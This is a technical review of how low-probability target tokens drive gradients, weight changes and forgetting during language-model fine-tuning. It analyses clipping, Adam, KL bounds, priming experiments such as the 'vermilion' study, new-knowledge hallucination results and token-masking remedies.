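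A large product of A, K and G at the start of training is therefore a reason to suspect interference, but it isn't enough to predict that the model will lose abilities.

### What clipping does to a large gradient

The decomposition assumes that the weights move in proportion to the gradient. In practice, software often modifies the gradient first.

Clipping by global norm measures the length of a whole batch's gradient over all weights together and, if it exceeds a limit c, multiplies the entire gradient by c divided by that length. With plain gradient descent, no step can then be longer than ηc, which is one reason Ren gives for neglecting the terms in η².

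Clipping shortens an overly long gradient by scaling every token's contribution equally, so unlikely tokens can still dominate the update. In the earlier 100-token answer, ten unlikely tokens made up 84% of the summed error, and they still do after clipping. If a few unlikely tokens make a batch's gradient ten times longer than the limit, clipping also shrinks the contribution of every likely token in that batch to a tenth.

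### What Adam does to a large gradient

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its close relative AdamW, as Khan and colleagues did in their experiments. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With the usual settings β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, and late enough in training that corrections for the first steps no longer matter, the rules are

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

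v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

step = η · m / √v

In Adam, multiplying all gradients by a constant c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the step stays the same. If unlikely tokens appear at the same rate throughout training, Adam removes their effect on the overall size of the gradient, but they still influence its direction.

A sudden spike doesn't cancel in the same way, because m reacts faster than v. Suppose that a weight has received almost no gradient for a long time, so that m and v are both near zero, and then receives a gradient g. Now m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². The size of the step is

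η · 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2 η

A single spike can't produce a step larger than about 3.2 times the learning rate η, however unlikely the target, because the spike's absolute size cancels out. For comparison, a weight that receives the same gradient at every step moves by η each time. The more the spike exceeds the weight's usual gradients, the closer the step gets to the limit. If those gradients have averaged out to zero, a spike ten times their typical size gives a step of about 0.95η, and one a hundred times their size gives about 3.0η. Under plain gradient descent without clipping, the hundredfold spike would give a step a hundred times the usual size.

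The weight also keeps moving after the spike, because m decays gradually. If there is no further gradient, each step is about a tenth smaller than the last, and together the steps move the weight by about 32 times the learning rate.

This effect is smaller in short runs. Early in training, Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, which makes the denominator relatively larger after a quiet period. The same spike gives a step of only 0.98η at step 100 and 2.5η at step 1,000. The limit also depends on the settings. It is η(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), so with β2 = 0.95, another common choice, it falls to 0.45η.

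Spikes of this kind are less likely in the whole batch's gradient than in the gradients of individual weights. A batch may contain thousands of tokens, and averaging shrinks each one's contribution. But the last-layer vector for a rare token such as "truncated" receives almost no gradient until that token appears as a target, and then a large one, so Adam may well take its largest steps on that vector. This vector affects other prompts only by making "truncated" more or less likely, unless the model also uses it to represent input tokens, as some models do.

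Adam also changes the overlap between prompts. Because it divides each weight's gradient by its own √v, weights whose past gradients were small count for more in K than they do under plain gradient descent. Su and Zhang found that the effects of small weight changes stayed proportional to the size of those changes throughout a run with plain gradient descent, but for only about ten steps with Adam. An overlap calculated from raw gradients is therefore only a rough guide to what an Adam update will do.

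### A bound on changes in test scores

A different piece of theory ignores the individual steps and compares the final model with the original. Khan and colleagues prove that if each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, the change in the average score satisfies

|change in score| ≤ average over prompts of √(2 · KL(fine-tuned ‖ original))

The KL divergence compares the two models' distributions over whole answers to each test prompt. The proof starts from the fact that the change in score on a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of the answer's score times its change in probability. Since no score exceeds 1, this sum is at most the sum of the absolute changes in probability. That second sum is twice the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so the change in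 score is at most √(2 · KL).

The second step in Khan and colleagues' derivation makes the bound twice as large as necessary. The total probability gained by some answers must equal the total lost by others. In the worst case, all the losing answers score 1 and all the gaining answers score 0, so the expected score falls by the total variation distance, not twice that distance. The standard bound for scores between 0 and 1 is therefore √(KL/2).

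Suppose that "ball" is the only correct answer in the seal example. The first step, training on "truncated" with an overlap of 0.8, lowers the average score by 0.015, from 0.600 to 0.585. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 0.00048, so the tighter bound limits the change to 0.016, and the published bound limits it to 0.031.

A score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more on the change carries no information. If the KL divergence is the same on every prompt, the published bound reaches 1 at a KL of 0.5 and the tighter one at 2. Long answers can reach these values even when the divergence per token is small, because the KL divergence of an answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. For a 200-token answer, the published bound reaches 1 at an average of 0.0025 per token, and the tighter one at 0.01.

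The bound limits how much a model can forget, but the KL divergence can be large even when the model has forgotten nothing. Suppose the original model began 1% of its answers with "Sure" and the fine-tuned one begins all of them that way, with no other change. The KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6, but both models get the same score on a test that checks only the final answer. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that always outputs its most likely token, because if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

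The bound protects an unrelated ability only if the KL divergence is also measured on prompts that test that ability. A small divergence on mathematics prompts doesn't rule out a large drop on a reading test. Khan and colleagues state this condition in the theorem, but describe their measurements inconsistently. Their main text refers to KL divergence on prompts from the new task, while an appendix refers to evaluation prompts. If they measured it on the new task, the theorem doesn't explain the relationship they found between KL divergence and forgetting.

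### What theory leaves to experiment

Theory doesn't determine how large K is between real tasks. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated it for models learning to refuse harmful requests. They used groups of 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts with alarming wording (such as "How to kill a python process"), and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between the first two groups was high and stayed roughly stable during training, and the models also learned to refuse more than 20% of the harmless but alarming prompts. When Lu and colleagues first trained the models to represent these two groups differently, the models refused fewer harmless requests. This supports a causal role for K, although the extra training may have changed other things too. The result also concerns similar prompts, where one would expect the overlap to be largest.

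Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, go further and argue that K is the dominant factor in forgetting because A and G are bounded. But the length of G, though bounded, still grows roughly fiftyfold as the target's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.001.

Their own measurements also suggest that the size of K isn't the whole explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model to solve jigsaw puzzles and estimated the overlap with its earlier ability to locate objects in images. Training on bare answers gave a much larger estimated overlap than training on answers with reasoning, and damaged that ability far more. But among the answers with reasoning, those written by GPT-4o caused more forgetting than those from a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, even though their estimated overlap was generally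 smaller. These estimates are lower bounds, obtained by dividing the observed change by the sizes of A and G.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to the fact that the model assigned lower probability to GPT-4o's answers. To first order, training on answer A changes the log-probability of answer B by the same amount as training on B changes that of A. So if learning the model's existing abilities made an answer likely, training on that answer should help preserve those abilities. The symmetry is correct, but we can't tell from an answer's high probability which earlier training produced it. The answer might be likely because of texts that have nothing to do with locating objects.

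The overlap K depends on the text before the target token and on the prompt whose answer might change, but not on the target itself. After "What do footballers kick? A", the overlap with the seal prompt is the same whether the reference answer continues with "ball" or "truncated". Only G differs, including the direction in which it pushes the logits. Unlikely tokens could still have a larger K, but only if they tend to occur after different kinds of text, for instance after an earlier word that the model would not have written. To find out whether K is larger for them, researchers would have to measure it separately at the positions of likely and unlikely tokens, using the same unrelated prompts for both.

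## Measured gradients and weight changes during fine-tuning

The gradient that one target token produces at the logits has a mathematical upper bound. That bound doesn't determine how large the gradient is in the weights, how often real training data contain unlikely targets, or how far the model has moved by the end of fine-tuning. Researchers have measured all three, mostly on mathematics and logic puzzles.

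### Where the pressure falls in outside answers

Word clouds from Diao and colleagues show that the cluster of confident conflicts they found in outside answers, but not in the model's own samples, consists largely of specific names and terms, such as "Jayden" and "modpacks", along with rare technical vocabulary and noise. High-entropy positions contain more words that direct an argument, such as "depends" and "vary". Many of the confident conflicts are probably milder than the football example suggests, because a wrong guess about a name hardly contradicts anything the model knows.

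Diao and colleagues also plotted the tokens by probability and entropy and coloured each one by the size of its gradient. The gradients are largest for low-probability tokens, including the confident conflicts. That fits the algebra, in which entropy has little effect on the length of the logit gradient. But they don't specify whether they calculated the gradients for the logits or the weights. If they used the logits, the plot only applies the formula to real data and adds no independent evidence about the weights. In the matching plot for their entropy-weighted loss, the confident conflicts have small gradients, which is inevitable because that loss multiplies them by a number near zero.

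Over ten passes through the data, ordinary SFT drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero, so their gradients shrank too.

A map of this kind shows which training tokens put pressure on the model. It can't show that this pressure causes forgetting, because it includes no scores on other abilities. Diao and colleagues base that claim on a separate experiment in which they masked the conflicts.

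Unlikely targets can be a small minority of the training tokens. *SoFT* (2026), a paper on replacing fixed targets with softer ones, reports that the base model gave 87.0% of the tokens in one set of terminal-use transcripts a probability p above 0.9. The remaining 13% had an error, 1 − p, of 0.1 or more.

The tokens with the largest gradients may not be the ones whose probabilities change fastest. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that stops updating a token once its probability has moved too far. The tokens that hit this limit were mostly expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait" and "alternatively", rather than names or rare terms. This evidence comes from a word cloud, though, so "wait" may stand out because it is common in long reasoning, while any one name is rare.

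### Updating only the likely or only the unlikely tokens

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with reinforcement learning on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver works out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. They measured each token's gradient over all the model's weights and found that its length was roughly proportional to 1 − p. The layers between the logits and the weights largely preserved this relationship in this experiment, though they could have distorted it.

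They then took single steps of plain gradient descent on part of each batch and averaged the results over ten batches. A step on only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the whole batch's probabilities in much the same way as a step on every token. It even changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than a step on only those tokens did.

This is good evidence that training on unlikely tokens changes the model's predictions for other tokens. But those other tokens came from the same batch of puzzles, where the overlap K between prompts should be large. The experiment didn't test prompts on other subjects, and Adam would have rescaled the steps.

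Many of the side effects also moved token probabilities in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues looked at tokens from well-scored answers, which the update should have made more likely. The higher a token's initial probability, the less often it rose. For tokens that started above 0.75, the probability rose slightly less than half the time.

To reduce this interference, they tried giving unlikely tokens less weight and, separately, updating them before the likely ones. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, these changes improved puzzle performance by 35.9% and 38.5% over the standard method. On mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Updating the likely tokens first made training collapse after the fourth pass. All these scores measure how well the models learned the trained task, not whether they forgot less.

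Performance fell markedly when Yang and colleagues left the likely tokens out of training. But Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked about as well after they cut the gradients at low-entropy positions, where most sampled tokens are likely ones. The results may differ because the two experiments used different criteria for which tokens to drop.

### What carries over to supervised fine-tuning

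The relationship between probability and gradient size should also hold in SFT, because both methods follow the gradient of log p, with SFT giving every target the same positive weight. For SFT, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient over the model's weights has a length of at least γ(1 − p), where γ is a positive lower limit on how strongly the logits respond to those weights. The proof assumes that such a limit exists. The bound doesn't establish their conclusion that less likely tokens inevitably produce larger gradients, because a likely token's gradient could be far above its own minimum. Yang and colleagues' measurement is better evidence for the relationship.

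The share of updates in the wrong direction may not carry over from reinforcement learning to SFT. In reinforcement learning, a negative update lowers the probability of a token from a poorly scored answer. Training can therefore raise a token's probability in one answer and lower it in a similar one. SFT raises the probability of every target token, so its targets compete directly only where similar contexts have different next tokens.

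Outside answers can contain many more unlikely tokens than a model's own samples, so unlikely tokens could dominate SFT even more than they dominated Yang and colleagues' batches.

### Gradients layer by layer

*What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2024) compared gradients across the layers of ten models, using 500 examples per task. It looked at gradients for the matrices of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, and measured the size of each gradient matrix by the sum of its singular values. Wikipedia passages on obscure subjects gave larger gradients than passages on popular ones.

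The contrast between bare answers and answers with reasoning was much greater. Bare answers gave larger gradients that also varied more from layer to layer, especially in the early layers. These are the average differences between neighbouring layers for one type of attention matrix, the value projection, in Qwen2-1.5B on algebra word problems:

| Training answer | Early layers | Last layers | All layers |
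|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 37.29 | 3.94 | 17.32 |
| Short reasoning | 5.08 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| Detailed reasoning by GPT-4o | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Li and colleagues interpret the large gradients as a sign that bare answers lie far from what the model learned in pretraining, and suggest that training on them might harm its original performance. Averaging over tokens could explain part of the difference. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.05 has an error of 0.95. The earlier 100-token answer contains ten tokens that are just as unlikely, but its average error is 0.11 because the model predicts the other ninety well. Length alone does not explain the difference, since Li and colleagues found that longer Wikipedia passages did not reproduce the effect of detailed reasoning. But detailed reasoning may add a larger share of easily predicted tokens than extra Wikipedia text does.

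Gradient size was also a poor guide to whether an answer without reasoning was correct, since wrong answers produced a similar pattern to right ones. For answers with detailed reasoning, shuffling sentences between solutions changed the gradients by roughly 40% to 80% on average, with the largest changes in the first few layers.

### How many weights change

Gradients describe how the loss pushes on the weights at one point in training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures the accumulated change by comparing models, many of them public releases, before and after training. It counts a weight as unchanged if the weight moved by no more than 0.00001. The paper's reinforcement learning group includes methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO).

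| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, public models | 68.5–96.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 6–15% |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers, one round | 91.2% |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers, repeated rounds | 69.4% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers | 6.8–7.7% |

The third and fourth rows suggest that SFT doesn't inherently change most weights. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on answers close to the model's own distribution is a primary reason for sparse changes. Gradient clipping and a KL penalty, which both limit large updates, made little difference to how many weights changed. But one of their own results fits the conclusion poorly, because 76.9% of weights stayed the same in a Mistral model that went straight from pretraining to a preference method called ORPO, on answers it had not generated.

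The learning rate is an alternative explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% look unchanged afterwards. This is because the model computes in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size.

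A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. If each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, this takes roughly 26 steps in one direction at 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical rate for reinforcement learning. At 10⁻⁵, the rate Diao and colleagues used for SFT, it takes about eight. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training runs entirely in 32-bit precision.

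*The Path Not Taken* (2025) allows for bfloat16 rounding when counting unchanged weights and still finds a gap between the methods. SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. This count doesn't correct for the methods' different learning rates. Isolating the effect of the data would require training the same model separately on its own answers and on outside answers, with the same settings.

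Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes, though sparse, were spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers and matrices. Even if only 5% of the weights change, that is 350 million in a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights gradually falls as reinforcement learning continues.

### How many predictions change

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured how much SFT and reinforcement learning changed models' weights and predictions. They used the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods, but don't report using the same learning rate. On average, SFT changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B by about 0.7% of their size, and reinforcement learning changed them by about 0.3%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were about 1.9% and 0.3%.

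To measure changes in predictions, they took a fine-tuned model's answers to competition mathematics problems and compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. They tested two reinforcement learning recipes on Qwen2.5-32B. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO, which permits larger changes, and at more than 98% under the more restrictive SimpleRL.

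Reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At the positions where DAPO had shifted the distribution strongly, with a divergence above 0.1, over 80% of the new top tokens had been among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had a base probability below 0.01. Under SimpleRL, almost none had a base probability that low. An SFT version of the same model, trained on 42,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, shifted more positions and more often promoted tokens that had been very unlikely under the base model.

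The positions that SFT shifted strongly were concentrated where the base model had been uncertain, more so than under DAPO. This fits poorly with the emphasis on confident conflicts, but Meng and colleagues caution that the base model may simply be less certain when it reads text written by the SFT model.

A small number of changed predictions can have a large effect. Meng and colleagues let the base model write most of each answer but took fewer than 4% of the tokens from the SimpleRL model. Accuracy rose from 8% to about 25%, the same level as the SimpleRL model. The promotions of very unlikely tokens could therefore matter even though they are rare. But these comparisons use mathematics and science questions, so they don't show how widely SFT changes a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to its training.

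### Familiar facts after training on unfamiliar ones

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, came closer to connecting unfamiliar answers with losses in other abilities. They sorted facts about places by how often a model completed them correctly before fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA-3-8B either on 1,920 facts it had never completed correctly or on 1,920 it had completed correctly more than 75% of the time.

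After training, both versions answered questions about other facts that the original model had known well. The version trained on unknown facts scored 83.5% on questions about places, while the version trained on familiar facts scored 93.2%. On 14 other topics, the scores were 80.3% and 88.4%. With larger training sets, the models' predictions on well-known facts also moved sharply away from the original model's, especially after training on poorly known facts.

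We would expect this pattern if unlikely targets caused broad and harmful changes. Another possible explanation is that training on answers the model doesn't know teaches it to guess. The test questions also resembled the training questions, so the result concerns related knowledge more than unrelated abilities.

Ye and colleagues then restored the original values of the weights that had changed most. They could reverse up to 90% of the updates without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10%. Much of a large weight change can therefore be unnecessary for the new task, and the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten.

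## Experiments that insert a single surprising text

An ordinary fine-tuning dataset contains so many likely and unlikely tokens that it is hard to trace a change in the model to any one of them. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoided this problem by adding a single unusual text to otherwise normal training and checking where one of its words turned up afterwards.

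Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword has 110 texts, ranging from true facts and dull stories to exaggerations, falsehoods and randomly shuffled words. Depending on the text, the same keyword can be anywhere from fairly predictable to almost impossible to predict.

Each text had its own training run, in which it replaced one of the eight samples in each batch for 20 consecutive steps during instruction tuning or 40 during further pretraining on Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma-2B, Llama-7B, two sizes of PaLM 2, and an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 called FLAN.

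### How far "vermilion" spread

One of the texts is about hurricanes and ends by claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, PaLM 2 also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology for the influence of one experience on the response to the next. They measure it alongside memorization:

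memorization score = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

priming score = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

P_before and P_after are the model's probabilities before and after training. The test prompts share the keyword's theme, so the prompts for "vermilion" are unfinished sentences about the colours of things.

As an invented example, suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" in the hurricane text from 0.00001 to 0.5, which gives a memorization score of 50,000. If the probability also rises from 0.00002 to 0.02 for sand and from 0.0001 to 0.01 for polluted water, the ratios are 1,000 and 100, and the priming score is their mean, 550. The model would still produce another word for sand 98% of the time.

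A high priming score therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the right answer, and the score doesn't measure abilities such as reading or arithmetic. But when Sun and colleagues sampled continuations from the trained models, the keyword appeared more often, and in some cases it replaced an answer the model had been confident of.

Priming was much weaker on prompts from other themes. For example, a text about a colour had a large effect on sentences about colours and a small one on sentences about countries or jobs. We would expect this if the overlap K between prompts determines where an update has its effect. The result supports the claim that training on an unlikely token can change answers to other prompts, mainly those on the same theme.

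### Predicting priming before training

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements made before training, including the text's length, its readability, the model's loss on the whole text, and the entropy and probability at the keyword. The keyword's probability correlated most strongly with the logarithm of the priming score. Texts caused very little priming unless this probability was below about 0.001. The pattern appeared in all three model families.

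Rare words such as "vermilion" may get high scores simply because their probabilities start so low, but this can't explain the pattern within a keyword. Training on each of the 110 texts starts from the same model, and the test prompts are the same, so the scores for a keyword all have the same denominator. The keyword's probability predicted priming better than the loss on the whole text did, which is less surprising because the score tracks only the keyword. Other unlikely words in a text might have spread too without affecting its score.

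When a text is repeated twenty times in a row, it makes up an eighth of all the training samples. But the relationship also appeared when the text occurred only once every 20 batches, and three presentations among 480 samples were enough to reveal it. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the keyword's probability predicted priming much less well, which suggests that the effect depends mainly on the weight updates.

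The size of the logit gradient can't explain a threshold near 0.001, because the error on the keyword is already close to its maximum well above that point:

| Keyword's probability before training | Error at the first step | Rise in log-odds needed to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 11.5 |

Keywords differ much more in how far their probability has to move. A very unlikely keyword stays unlikely for more steps, so training pushes its probability up at nearly full strength for longer.

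Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that surprising texts cause more priming because memorizing them requires a larger change in probability. The final memorization score is of little use for testing this because, once the model has learned the text, the score is roughly 1 divided by the keyword's initial probability and adds little information beyond it. They instead tracked the memorization and priming scores over the first five training steps.

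In PaLM 2, the texts whose memorization scores rose most also tended to cause the most priming. In Llama and Gemma, the two scores did not rise together. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM 2 despite having the same architecture, so a model's earlier training may matter. Sun and colleagues write that they do not yet understand the mechanism.

### Making the same claim less surprising

The correlation doesn't establish that surprise causes priming. Texts with unlikely keywords also tend to be stranger in other ways, with more falsehoods or odder stories, and any of these differences might cause the priming.

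To test the causal claim more directly, Sun and colleagues rewrote texts to lead up to the keyword while keeping their content. For example, one text claims that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version first says that the banana is "a bright red-orange color" and then names the colour vermilion, which makes the keyword much easier to predict.

They did this for the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each of the twelve keywords, although an appendix lists the experiment among those that used only four keywords. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

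Some decline in priming was likely anyway, because new versions of texts selected as the most extreme will probably be less extreme on average. But Sun and colleagues also tried ordinary paraphrases and texts that spelled out the consequences of the claim, and both reduced priming less. This makes it more plausible that the keyword's higher probability explains at least part of the difference.

The rewritten text still makes the same strange claim about bananas, so much of the surprise moves from "vermilion" to "red-orange". The priming score counts only the original keyword, so it would not show whether the model had started to call sand red-orange. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the score to synonyms and related terms. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the priming disappeared and how much moved to another word.

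### Discarding the largest weight changes

The second intervention edits the model after training instead of changing the text. Sun and colleagues reset the 8% of weights that had changed most over the 20 steps to their earlier values and kept the other changes. The median priming score fell by 96% in PaLM 2, and by about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama. Memorization was largely intact, and the editing didn't worsen PaLM 2's next-word predictions on Wikipedia.

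They found this by accident. Earlier work had shown that keeping only a small share of the largest changes often preserves what a model has learned, and in PaLM 2, keeping the top 15% preserved both memorization and priming. But when they kept only the next 15%, priming fell. Discarding the top 4% reduced priming only slightly.

The model could recall the text from the largest changes alone or from most of the rest, so the text must be stored redundantly. Ye and colleagues could undo many of the largest changes without lowering accuracy, which also suggests redundancy. Priming depended much more on the largest changes than recall did.

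This is good evidence that the largest weight changes contribute to priming, but it tests the role of surprise less directly. The procedure removes changes regardless of which token caused them, including those from the seven ordinary samples in each batch. A large total change also may not come from a large gradient. Sun and colleagues trained with Adam, which often moves weights furthest when they are pushed in the same direction at every step, and repeating one text 20 times pushes weights in this way. It would be useful to test whether priming falls as much when all the changes are shrunk equally until the total change is just as small.

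### Nonsense spread less than coherent falsehoods

The 2025 experiments grew out of a smaller study. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) invented five facts that contradict common knowledge and inserted them while fine-tuning PaLM models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters. One of these facts was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. After training on it, the model also used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travel and their DNA content.

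For comparison, the team wrote a mundane version of each fact, with the same keywords in sensible sentences, and a jumbled version, with its words in random order. Both caused significantly less priming than the original, coherent falsehood.

The mundane versions fit the later finding about surprise, but the jumbled ones are harder to reconcile with it. A word in a random sequence should also be very unlikely, so low probability alone doesn't seem enough to cause strong priming. Jumbled text may prime less because it resembles the test prompts less. The false fact uses "79" as a quantity describing mammals, much as the test prompts do, while the jumbled text has "79" followed by "toilet". The comparison used only five facts and three test prompts, which is too few to show how general the difference is.

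The model also remembered the coherent falsehoods for more than 10,000 further training steps without seeing them again, much longer than it remembered the other two versions. The weight changes from learning a false fact were almost orthogonal to those from the main fine-tuning task, with a cosine similarity of 0.003. By comparison, the changes from two successive blocks of training on the same fact had a similarity of 0.88. A model can therefore retain a surprising fact for a long time even if learning it doesn't consistently move the weights in the same direction as training on another task, or in the opposite direction.

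The 2024 study also edited the weight changes, but in the opposite way. Every 500 steps, it kept the largest 15% and discarded the rest. This nearly erased the false fact and left performance on the main task largely intact. The results may differ from those of the 2025 study because of how often the model saw the text. The 2025 study included the text in every batch, while in the 2024 study the false fact appeared only once every 25 to 800 steps, so the main task probably caused most of the largest changes. Whether a surprising text causes the largest changes thus depends on what else is in the training data.

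### New facts and the loss of old ones

Priming scores measure whether a word has spread, but not whether the model has lost knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested for lost knowledge with larger sets of new facts. They asked PaLM 2-S each question in their dataset many times, with different examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

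The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, its answers to other questions got worse. In a linear fit, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and by 0.3 points on seven types of question absent from training. The effect was much larger when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on facts the original model reliably knew was 95.6% when training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

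Most of the damage came late in training, as the model memorized the unknown answers, although those answers were least likely and their logit errors largest at the start. With early stopping, after five to ten passes, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference to test accuracy. The model still got most of those facts wrong at that point. For each one it got wrong, the correct answer contained at least one token with a probability of one half or less, and therefore an error of at least one half. Repeated large errors had thus done little measurable harm by then.

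This may be because the gradients from different facts partly cancel while the model is learning what kind of answer to give, and cancel less once it starts to store individual facts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest instead that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model did answer.

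### Later tests of why old facts suffer

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

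They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million facts, the name-like places cost it 39 points on real places, while the codes cost it at most four at any scale. Partly scrambled names fell in between:

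| Label of the invented place | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of accuracy on known facts after 10,000 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is hard to explain if any unfamiliar fact simply teaches the model to guess, because every row had the same number of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between similar internal representations. But the facts about name-like places may also have contradicted more confident predictions, since the model could well be more confident about the country of a place that sounds Italian than about that of a random code. Separating the two explanations would require matching the probabilities of the answers as well as the number of facts.

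Persistent errors on unlikely answers do not always cause forgetting. In a further experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It learned just 1% of the unknown facts, so its errors on them remained, but its accuracy on other known facts was still 93%. In the larger models, training all the attention weights did cause forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

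The model could also learn the new facts without losing many old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained it briefly on known facts and saved a copy. During the rest of training, they penalized it for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's, a method called self-distillation. It learned 93% of the new facts, almost as many as with ordinary SFT, and still answered 91% of the other known questions correctly. When they instead penalized the distance between the two models' weights, it answered only 81% of those questions correctly.

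In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how the damage spreads between tasks, using invented people with birth years, death years, university subjects and universities. They trained a model on a reasoning task about people it didn't know, then tested it on variants of that task about people it did know. Similarity in wording affected performance more than similarity in meaning. Performance fell by 16.6% on a variant that shared 89% of its tokens with the original but had a different meaning, and by 6.7% on one that had the same meaning but shared only 62% of its tokens.

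The affected models also gave less attention weight to the person's name in the question. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy fell less on the same type of question and on real-world facts, which suggests that these changes contribute to the errors.

Much of the damage was reversible. Dang and colleagues trained models on unknown facts and then on a smaller set of known facts, equal to 20% of the training data. On questions about the invented people, these models did almost as well as a model trained only on known facts, and on real-world questions they did slightly better. Training on the same data in random order helped less. Accuracy also recovered for types of fact that the final set didn't cover, so the models had probably kept much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost and had only become worse at retrieving it.

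## Masking or weakening unlikely tokens to protect other abilities

If training on unlikely tokens causes forgetting, a model trained on the same answers without learning from those tokens should keep more of its other abilities. Some teams mask the unlikely tokens, which keeps them in the input but excludes them from the loss. Others multiply the tokens' loss by a small weight or limit how far training can raise their probability.

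### Masking confident conflicts

Diao and colleagues ranked the target tokens in their training answers by probability and by entropy, and masked those in the bottom 15% of both rankings. The masked tokens make up at most 15% of the total, and probably far less, because the model is usually right about the next token when it is confident. Forgetting nearly disappeared on their general tests. They take this as confirmation that forgetting is mainly caused by confident conflicts, where the model confidently predicts a token other than the target.

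Masking can also cost the model some of what it should learn. In a related run, Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. The average mathematics score ended at 65.6, below the 68.3 of the model before fine-tuning. They therefore replaced the mask with a gradual weight:

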